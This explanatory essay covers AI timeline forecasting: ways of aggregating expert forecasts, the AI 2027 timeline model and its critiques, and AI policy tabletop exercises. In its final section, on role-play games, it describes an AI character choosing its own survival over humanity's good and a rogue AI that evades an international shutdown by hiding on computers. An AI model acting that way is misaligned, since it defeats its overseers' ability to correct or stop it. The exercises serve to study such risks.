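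When several experts revise their forecasts in response to the same report, their revisions are not independent pieces of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes a case from November 2026, when a METR report led several prominent forecasters to move their dates at about the same time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the changes, but put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project did. He also complained that the forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, since the companies had already been saying how fast their internal work was going.

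Some named forecasters grade their own forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panel member, reviewed his record and other people's in October 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he counts three formal forecasts where the outcome fell within his stated range and two that were much too slow. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the result still awaits formal validation.

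### Combining three forecasts

Whichever method a team chooses, it usually has to combine several answers into one. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol forecast when AGI will arrive. Ann's median is 2030, Bob's is 2040 and Carol's is 2080. The table gives the probability each assigns to AGI arriving by the end of certain years. The last row is the mixture, the average of the three probabilities in each column.

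| | 2030 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 75% | 80% | 84% | 96% |
| Bob | 10% | 50% | 60% | 68% | 91% |
| Carol | 0% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 50% |
| Mixture | 20% | 43% | 50% | 56% | 79% |

The average of the three median dates is (2030 + 2040 + 2080) / 3, or 2050, and the middle date is 2040. The mixture reaches 50 percent in 2045. All three are reasonable summaries of the same forecasts, but they span a decade.

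They also react differently to an outlier. If Carol changes her median to 2200 and gives AGI no chance before 2050, the average date jumps from 2050 to 2090, while the middle date stays at 2040. The mixture's median moves only to about 2049, because Carol's forecast supplies only a third of the mixture's probability.

Grace and colleagues use a mixture, which lets them include people who think a milestone will never happen. They recorded "never" as 100 million years. The exact figure makes no difference in the mixture, whereas averaging the dates would have given an absurdly late result. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee take the middle probability for each year. In the example, this reproduces Bob's row, and Ann and Carol affect the result only by keeping Bob in the middle.

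For planning, the first column may matter more than any of the medians. The mixture gives AGI a 20 percent chance by 2030, which someone who heard only "2040" or asked only Bob would not guess.

### Weighting experts by test questions

In the example, every expert's estimate has equal weight. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, published a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers will fall into them.

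Cooke's calibration score is based on how far the expert's results depart from that pattern. The analyst calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), summing over the four ranges, where *p* is the expected share for each range, *s* is the observed share, and *N* is the number of questions. The score is the probability, read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance.

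Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. The sum is about 0.9 and the score about 0.83. A second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, and they contain 3, 2, 3 and 2 of the true answers, so half the answers lie outside the expert's 90 percent ranges. The sum is about 10.6 and the score about 0.014, so the first expert scores roughly 60 times higher.

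The analyst then weights each expert by multiplying the calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Without the information score, an expert could earn a high weight with ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight. The final forecast is a mixture like the one in the table, with these weights instead of equal thirds.

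Apparently nobody has applied the full method to dates for advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee took a step toward it in their 2018 survey by including four test questions about the near future, such as whether largely self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2019. Some of these questions could not yet be scored when they wrote, so they used a cruder rule and flagged anyone who had answered 0 or 100 percent, because they thought nobody without inside information should be certain. The 41 experts they flagged, out of 157, gave median dates that did not differ significantly from everyone else's, but wider ranges for the most distant milestones. The researchers called the exercise inconclusive.

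The answers to LEAP's questions are now becoming known, so the questions could serve as the test items that a proper attempt at Cooke's method would need. But the weights would then be based on skill at predicting next year's test scores, which may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive. And if every expert errs in the same direction, no set of weights can remove the error from the group's answer.

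### AI knowledge or forecasting skill

The evidence for skilled generalists comes from other kinds of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

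In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, and AI experts did better. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to eighteen months.

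This does not show that AI researchers are good forecasters. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, which now looks about 28 years too late. Company leaders see unreleased systems, which helps, but they also profit when investors believe in rapid progress. All these comparisons come from a period when AI progress sped up, so someone who always predicts fast progress would have scored well even without understanding why it was happening, and a slowdown would reverse the ranking.

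The two groups' forecasts have also moved closer together. In LEAP's eighth wave, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the experts expected it by 2030. The median year for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes.

AI systems now offer skilled forecasts at little cost. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports no statistically significant difference between the results of ten professional forecasters and those of a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Scenario writers most need answers to conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI had earlier done significantly worse on these, and that it is still unclear how much it has improved.

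When the groups disagree, a department can still repeat the calculation for its £1 billion safeguard with each group's probability of Take-Off. If both probabilities are above 5 percent, it should buy the safeguard and doesn't need to decide which group to believe. If one is above 5 percent and the other below, it has to find out why the groups differ, which it can't do from the probabilities alone.

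## Building the timeline model behind a scenario

A timeline model can show why two groups of forecasters disagree. Its builder splits the question into parts, puts a number on each and calculates a date. A critic can then change one number to see how far the date moves. AI 2027 published the code of its timeline model, and several outsiders examined it. Their findings led to substantial changes in the model.

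Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder for its own use. Under their full definition, the company must be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown delays progress. Nikola Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR, the organization that measures time horizons.

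### Extending the time horizon

The first of their two methods extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AIs can complete until it reaches the length required of a superhuman coder. It starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate.

The forecasters then had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's middle estimate was a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought the AI would have to handle real projects that take about six months. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were competent but not the best in their field and did not know the code beforehand.

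METR found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then added about four months to their forecast for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI than they have released.

Nearly every input is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. The program draws a random value for each input from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. These values never fall below zero but are occasionally very large. The median is the geometric mean of the two bounds, so Lifland's range for the required horizon, from one month to 1,200 years, has a median of ten years. Each set of draws produces one date, and the program repeats the process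 thousands of times to get a probability distribution over dates.

The program also samples the shape of the trend at random. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10 percent to slowing growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent longer.

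### Deriving the superexponential curve

Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the last. The first *n* doublings then take

T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + T₀(1 − a)² + … = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Setting this equal to the elapsed time *t* and solving for *n* gives n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a). Each doubling multiplies the starting horizon H₀ by two, so the horizon after *t* months is

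H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative because 1 − a is less than 1. As *t* approaches T₀/a, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With T₀ at 4.5 months and *a* at 0.1, this happens after 45 months, around the start of 2029.

The curve reaches both forecasters' thresholds before then. The table uses 160 working hours per month and 2,000 per year, and leaves out all the other adjustments.

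| Threshold | Working hours | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 240 | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland: 10 years | 20,000 | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer on the exponential curve, but only 8 months longer on the superexponential curve. The exact threshold therefore matters little to someone who accepts the superexponential curve.

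### Adding AI's help with research

Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up AI research well before a superhuman coder arrived. They measured progress in months at the 2024 pace and used a multiplier for how much faster AI makes the search for better algorithms. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and, by the time a superhuman coder exists, reaches 5.5 in Jurkovic's middle estimate and 8.5 in Lifland's. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power. AI assistance does not increase computing power in the model, so the overall speed is the average of the multiplier and 1.

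In the published code, the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal step toward the milestone. Lifland's superexponential case needs 37 months of progress plus 4 for cost and speed. At the rising pace, those 41 months of progress take about 21 calendar months. Progress also speeds up in the exponential case, so the horizon in the runs labeled "exponential" grows faster than exponentially over calendar time.

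### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of numerically scored AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and defined "saturation" as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. An AI that saturates the benchmark would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so the forecasters estimated how long it would take to close each remaining gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

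| Gap (months at the 2024 pace, medians) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
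| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program draws correlated lengths for the gaps, on the assumption that if one gap proves hard, the others probably will too. It then adds up the lengths, applies the research speedup and counts forward from the date of saturation.

Data on time horizons and prices inform two of the rows. The others, including the row on feedback, are much closer to guesswork. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts. Nobody knew how well the same agents would do on a vaguely described project with no score to check. FutureSearch allowed a year and a half for the feedback row, three times as long as Lifland.

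FutureSearch endorses the method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, but got a median of January 2032 with its own inputs, while Lifland got December 2028 with his. Lifland's first method gave a median of August 2027, but he trusted it less because it represents all the gaps with a single required horizon. After allowing for factors that neither method covers, his overall median was 2030.

### Inputs without a range

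In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and concluded that it lacked both a strong theoretical basis and a proper test against data. Titotal also criticized how the team presented the model to the public, but most of the critique concerns the mathematics and the code.

One of its first objections is that two inputs had no range. Every run started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR reported error bars, and every superexponential run made each doubling exactly 10 percent shorter than the last. The second omission is serious because the curve takes 51 months to reach Lifland's threshold if doublings shorten by 5 percent, 37 months at 10 percent, and 28 months at 15 percent.

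AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, accepts that a range for the starting horizon would be plausible but predicts that it would make little difference. That is true on the superexponential curve, where starting from 30 minutes brings Lifland's threshold forward by less than a month. On the exponential curve, it brings it forward by 4.5 months. Lifland had by then given the 10 percent figure a range, which moved the median of each method by about a month. The medians moved so little because a range on both sides of the old value mostly spreads the dates out.

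titotal also objected to extending the recent doubling time of 4.5 months far into the future, because the speedup since 2024 might be temporary. The AI Futures Project added a note saying that it had done this, and by December had raised its own estimate to between 5.5 and 6 months. New data did not settle the matter. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 26 minutes in August 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months if one counts from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting from the model's publication at the start of April gives about 5. (The reply says 4, but it counts 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August, when there are 4.2.)

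### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The date at which the superexponential curve becomes infinite, T₀/a, does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. titotal reports that the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, which adds about 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years on an exponential curve, but on the superexponential curve they add only about 8 months to the time needed to reach Lifland's threshold, because the later doublings take almost no time.

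The AI Futures Project replied that the test lowers the starting horizon but should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling, in the Project's view, depends on how capable AI already is. Making both changes shifts the whole curve to the right. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years, and the model would no longer produce the absurd result.

The reply shows that the curve can be used consistently. But the original code did not link the two inputs, so someone who changed only one would get a strange answer without warning. The reply also leaves the forecast heavily dependent on T₀ and *a*, and the data provided little information about *a*.

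### The case for a curve that bends upward

Lifland and Jurkovic originally gave several reasons to expect each doubling to be easier than the last. One was that companies used to wait longer before releasing a model, but titotal showed that this implies slower progress. If a company held an old model back for seven months and a new one for one month, the improvement between them took six months longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

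They defended the rest and said they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45 percent chance. Their main argument, which METR had also made, is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, the time horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

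An infinite horizon made no sense to titotal, because a person with unlimited time could achieve a great deal. The AI Futures Project answered that METR defines the length of a task by how long people take to do it. By that definition, an AI with an infinite horizon only has to succeed at 80 percent of the tasks people can do, however long those tasks take, rather than solve every conceivable problem.

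This is a good answer, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. The trend could stay close to exponential for years and turn upward only near the end, as the authors concede. Their second argument is meant to fill this gap. They say that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and the ability to notice and correct mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so the later doublings should be easier. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

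Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard different doublings in task length would be, before working out what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of tasks taking a few hours with tasks taking a few weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less effort than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 percent. By his own estimates, the model's curve rises too quickly at short horizons and too slowly at long ones. He found no better curve that was similarly simple, so he kept it.

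Other readers can reasonably reject it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, reports that its writer had already looked at the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it seemed suspicious.

### Where the code and the write-up differed

The write-up describes fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, and the curve predicted saturation in 2026. titotal found that the simulation did not use this curve. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of saturation dates. Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031.

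The fit also depended on a guess about where the S-shaped curve levels off, which early data rarely show. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a maximum of about 2.0, well above their saturation score of 1.5. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the curve suggested that AI had almost reached it already. Nobody in the dispute believed that, but it shows that the scores alone gave little information about the maximum.

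The AI Futures Project defended the judgment behind the ranges, saying it had reasons to think the fit was too narrow. The write-up did list these ranges, as titotal acknowledged in a correction. But the project agreed that it should have explained the adjustment more clearly, and that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and had been kept partly because time was short.

By running the research speedup formula backward in time, titotal found a more consequential error. The formula implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by 3 to 30 percent.

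The cause was a bug. Lifland intended the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, but the code made the whole multiplier grow that way. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, when it should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. With the corrected formula, the 41 months of progress in Lifland's superexponential case take about 27 calendar months instead of 21. Across all the simulations, the correction delays the median by about 9 months.

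The authors took responsibility for the bug and said they would have found it if they had compared the model with the past before publishing. After the correction, the superexponential runs match earlier time horizons much better, and the exponential runs match them worse. The authors attribute the better match largely to luck, since they had not aimed for it.

### Six curves through the same points

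METR's trend rested on 11 data points. In a critique, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument about which points to trust.

| Story behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
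|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with the research speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these curves and did not offer an alternative model, expecting that it would be just as shaky. The advice is to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

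The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, and said that this part of the critique would have fit on its own blog. But it argues that people have to act on some view of when AGI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school, for example, gives up a lot now for benefits over a whole career. Ignoring AGI in that decision because the forecasts are uncertain implicitly assumes that AGI is far away. The group argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It defends the model's complexity in a similar way. If the forecasters left out a factor that they thought mattered, they would have to adjust for it in their heads, where nobody could check the adjustment.

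Lifland and Kokotajlo called the timeline model the "least bad" available. They also thought publishing it would show readers how they had reached their dates and give others something to improve.

Their argument is a good reason to build models, and the episode supports it, since nobody could have made the critique if the team had published only a date. But the argument is little help in deciding how far to trust a model's answer. METR's long-run trend is also a model, with far fewer guesses, and it puts Lifland's threshold eight years later than the August 2027 median of his first method.

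### The revision of May 2025

Lifland had already revised the model on 7 May, before the critique appeared, but the team did not put the changes on its website until June. Peter Johnson, another reader of the code, had suggested or inspired all of them. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change.

The largest change was to account for diminishing returns to research as the easier ideas run out. In the original model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software kept improving twice as fast forever. In the revised version, each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, so progress slows unless effort keeps growing. This moved the median 13 months later in the first method and 8 months later in the second.

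Lifland also let the program switch to superexponential growth during a run, with a higher chance at longer horizons, instead of fixing this at the start. He argued that the case for easier doublings is stronger for tasks that take months or years. This change added five months to the first method's median and took one month off the second's. Together, the changes moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030.

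titotal looked at the new version briefly and was not persuaded. Growth now became superexponential sooner or later in about 90 percent of runs, and Lifland had not yet explained the delayed start or compared the results with past data.

The revision did not fix the bug in the research speedup. Fixing it and a few smaller errors moves the first method's median to November 2029 and lowers the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The AI Futures Project called errors of this size normal in a young field. It may be right, but a reader in April 2025 could not have known that careful checking would lower the probability so much.

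### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025 the team replaced both methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) joins the timeline forecast to the forecast of what happens afterward, and divides the story into three stages:

1. AI gradually takes over coding until it reaches the "Automated Coder" milestone, when it could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
2. AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researchers and can do all AI research.
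3. AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. Progress speeds up if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and may otherwise slow until more computing power arrives.

The model expresses capability as effective compute, the computing power that a developer limited to the training methods of a fixed date would need to match an AI. Better methods and bigger computers both raise it. The model uses time horizons more narrowly than before, to help set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the model calculates how quickly the company reaches that level. Research also requires computing power for experiments, so a company with unlimited AI coders would still have to wait for results.

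*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the two models. With every input at Lifland's median and superexponential growth, the old model's first method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicts December 2031. About two of the five extra years come from a smaller research speedup before the milestone, and the difference in speedup is partly due to diminishing returns and the bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, the need for experiments another, and new estimates of the inputs a third. The AI Futures Project says these improvements to the model changed its views more than any new evidence about AI did. The ranges in the original inputs could not reveal this kind of error because they covered only the factors the team had thought to include.

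The new model addresses several of titotal's objections. It has no RE-Bench step. Simulations begin in 2012, so users can compare them with what happened, and the team used such comparisons when choosing the formulas and inputs. A website lets anyone change the inputs and see how the curves change.

But the model still uses a superexponential curve. In Lifland's median estimate, each doubling now takes about 8 percent less effective compute than the last. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model predicts the Automated Coder in 2029. When he switched to a plain exponential and kept everything else the same, the date moved to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

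The new model is also more complicated. It has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026). Kwa found that changing one of them, the factor by which each doubling becomes easier or harder, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the human effort available for each is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*). That is a factor of 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99 percent. Kwa assumed that AI never does all of them. The median date for 99 percent was still late 2032, which suggests that fast progress does not depend on the superexponential curve. However,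 Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and took the inputs largely from other timeline models and asking around. The model probably could not be tested against past data, because AI did little of the research before 2025. The two models share enough assumptions that their agreement is only modest evidence.

The AI Futures Project has since updated its inputs regularly, beginning with its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In mid-2026 it also conceded much of the argument about time horizons, writing that relying on them had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs and people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. It added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their software engineers.

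The team prefers the second of these. In a simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made the engineers twice as fast, and that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months. He put an Automated Coder at a speedup of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The weak point is the estimate that AI made the engineers twice as fast. It draws partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 and was probably biased downward. If the true figure were 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation would give about 44 months.

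All three approaches gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw the simple version's prediction before setting his numbers for the speedup.

The team also decided that its dates should assume AI progresses as fast as the technology allows, without predicting whether governments would slow it down.

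## Running tabletop exercises

Scenario writers have to decide what governments do, which a timeline model can leave out, as the AI Futures Project's does. For example, they must decide how the president responds on learning that China has stolen an American company's best AI, and they can't work that out by extrapolating trends. In a tabletop exercise, players with opposing aims make these decisions, and a facilitator works out what happens when their plans conflict.

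### How an exercise is run

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe more than 30 early events of the game that became Intelligence Rising, with between 3 and 70 people at each. Most of the games went roughly like this:

1. The facilitator chose a starting date, between 2020 and 2028, and described the state of the world.
2. Players chose or received their roles. Sometimes the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand, working out what that role wanted.
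3. In each turn, which stood for one or two years, players negotiated and then took private and public actions. A president might sign a research agreement in public and order the theft of the partner's work in private.
4. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes with the help of a random number, and described the changed world. The next turn began from there, and a game had four to eight turns.
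5. In the debrief, the facilitator revealed what had been secret. Players compared the result with their goals, and recorded what had surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with.

Private moves let a forecaster see how people decide with incomplete information. For example, a player might suspect that a rival has a hidden project but have to act without knowing. This is hard to reproduce by writing alone, because a writer knows every character's secrets and can easily let the characters act on information they shouldn't have.

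The organizers asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. They wanted about one action in ten to be something the player thought the real actor had only a 10 percent chance of doing.

Results still depend heavily on the facilitator. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a mostly contented public supported by a universal basic income, and China preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent. The facilitator had decided how fast technology advanced and what each action led to, so the unemployment figure was not a forecast by the players.

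### Intelligence Rising

Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across free-form games because each explored a different situation, so they wrote fixed rules for part of the game. Eight people played the leaders of the American and Chinese governments and of two companies, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent. AI advanced along a "technology tree", a chart in which each discovery makes later ones possible, and a team rolled one die for every unit of research talent it put into a project. In almost all the games, players kept putting as much research effort as they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous.

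*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Futures*, describes 43 later games that three of the game's designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either secret. The facilitator decides which actions work, partly from scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power and for money. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

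Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that recurred across games. Spying was widespread, and players who had neglected security often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their AI or their research secrets. Companies told governments how much safety mattered, then took less care over it as competition intensified. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one party cheated.

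No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games and many players knew the arguments for caution. This suggests that a race can push even well-informed people into risks they would otherwise reject. But the game also rewards taking the risk, because teams have victory conditions and often reach this AI only on the final turn, so a team that waits has no later turn in which to benefit.

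The rules encourage several of the other patterns more directly.

| Pattern the facilitators reported | Rule or ruling that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Companies advance faster than governments can respond | The designers built the game so that this happens unless governments act early |
| Nationalizing AI companies is easier in China than in the United States | American attempts have to pass extra checks, for example for opposition in Congress |
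| Elections disrupt American strategy | The United States holds an election every two turns, with a dice roll to help decide it |
| The world becomes less stable | New AI products cause harms that lower a stability score unless players deal with them |

If these rules describe the real world well, the designers knew that before the first game, and 43 games added little evidence for it. A more informative observation is that people playing the Chinese government and its company spent most of their turns planning together around one table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate.

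The way people play Chinese roles mainly shows how they imagine China. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, 7 in the United States, 8 online and none in China. The facilitators noticed that many players were much less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea of China winning an AI race. They had often seen people playing its government put safety first, but this is weak evidence about what Beijing would do.

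Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth and tended to be interested in AI risk already. The facilitators recorded what happened on a form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings rely partly on memory. Each facilitator listed answers to three questions, and a colleague who had not run any of the games helped group the answers. The paper describes most patterns with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. Its breakdown of paid and unpaid games is also off by one, since 22 and 17 add up to 39 and the stated total is 38.

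The game's designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to show players that it could be faster than they expected. By 2024, they thought the faster pace had, by accident, been more accurate than their estimates. The players didn't contribute to this accuracy, because the pace was part of the game's design.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises while it was writing AI 2027. The exercises now start in April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and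 journalists.

A later version starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* listing by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists the roles as the US government, a leading AI company's management and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

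In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. He rolled dice to determine his character's motives and got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The game assumed that the AI's abilities would grow at the pace forecast in AI 2027, so the players could explore the consequences of that pace but not test whether the forecast was right.

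Adler also pointed out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A game played this way may understate the danger. A facilitator can correct for that by letting more of the AI's plans succeed, but then the outcome depends on how powerful the facilitator thinks a superintelligence would be.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a player's account of a game in Washington. When the AI openly turned against people, the players shut down AI internationally and unplugged the servers. That took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the AIs that might have been able to fight it. At the end, most players agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone, so they had lost. The game drew attention to the practical problems that a shutdown takes time and removes possible defenders. But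 the defeat depended on the players' views of what a superintelligence could do, which they may well have held before the game.

Most of the project's exercises end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. Whether the AI follows human intentions varies between exercises and depends partly on dice rolled before anyone makes a move.

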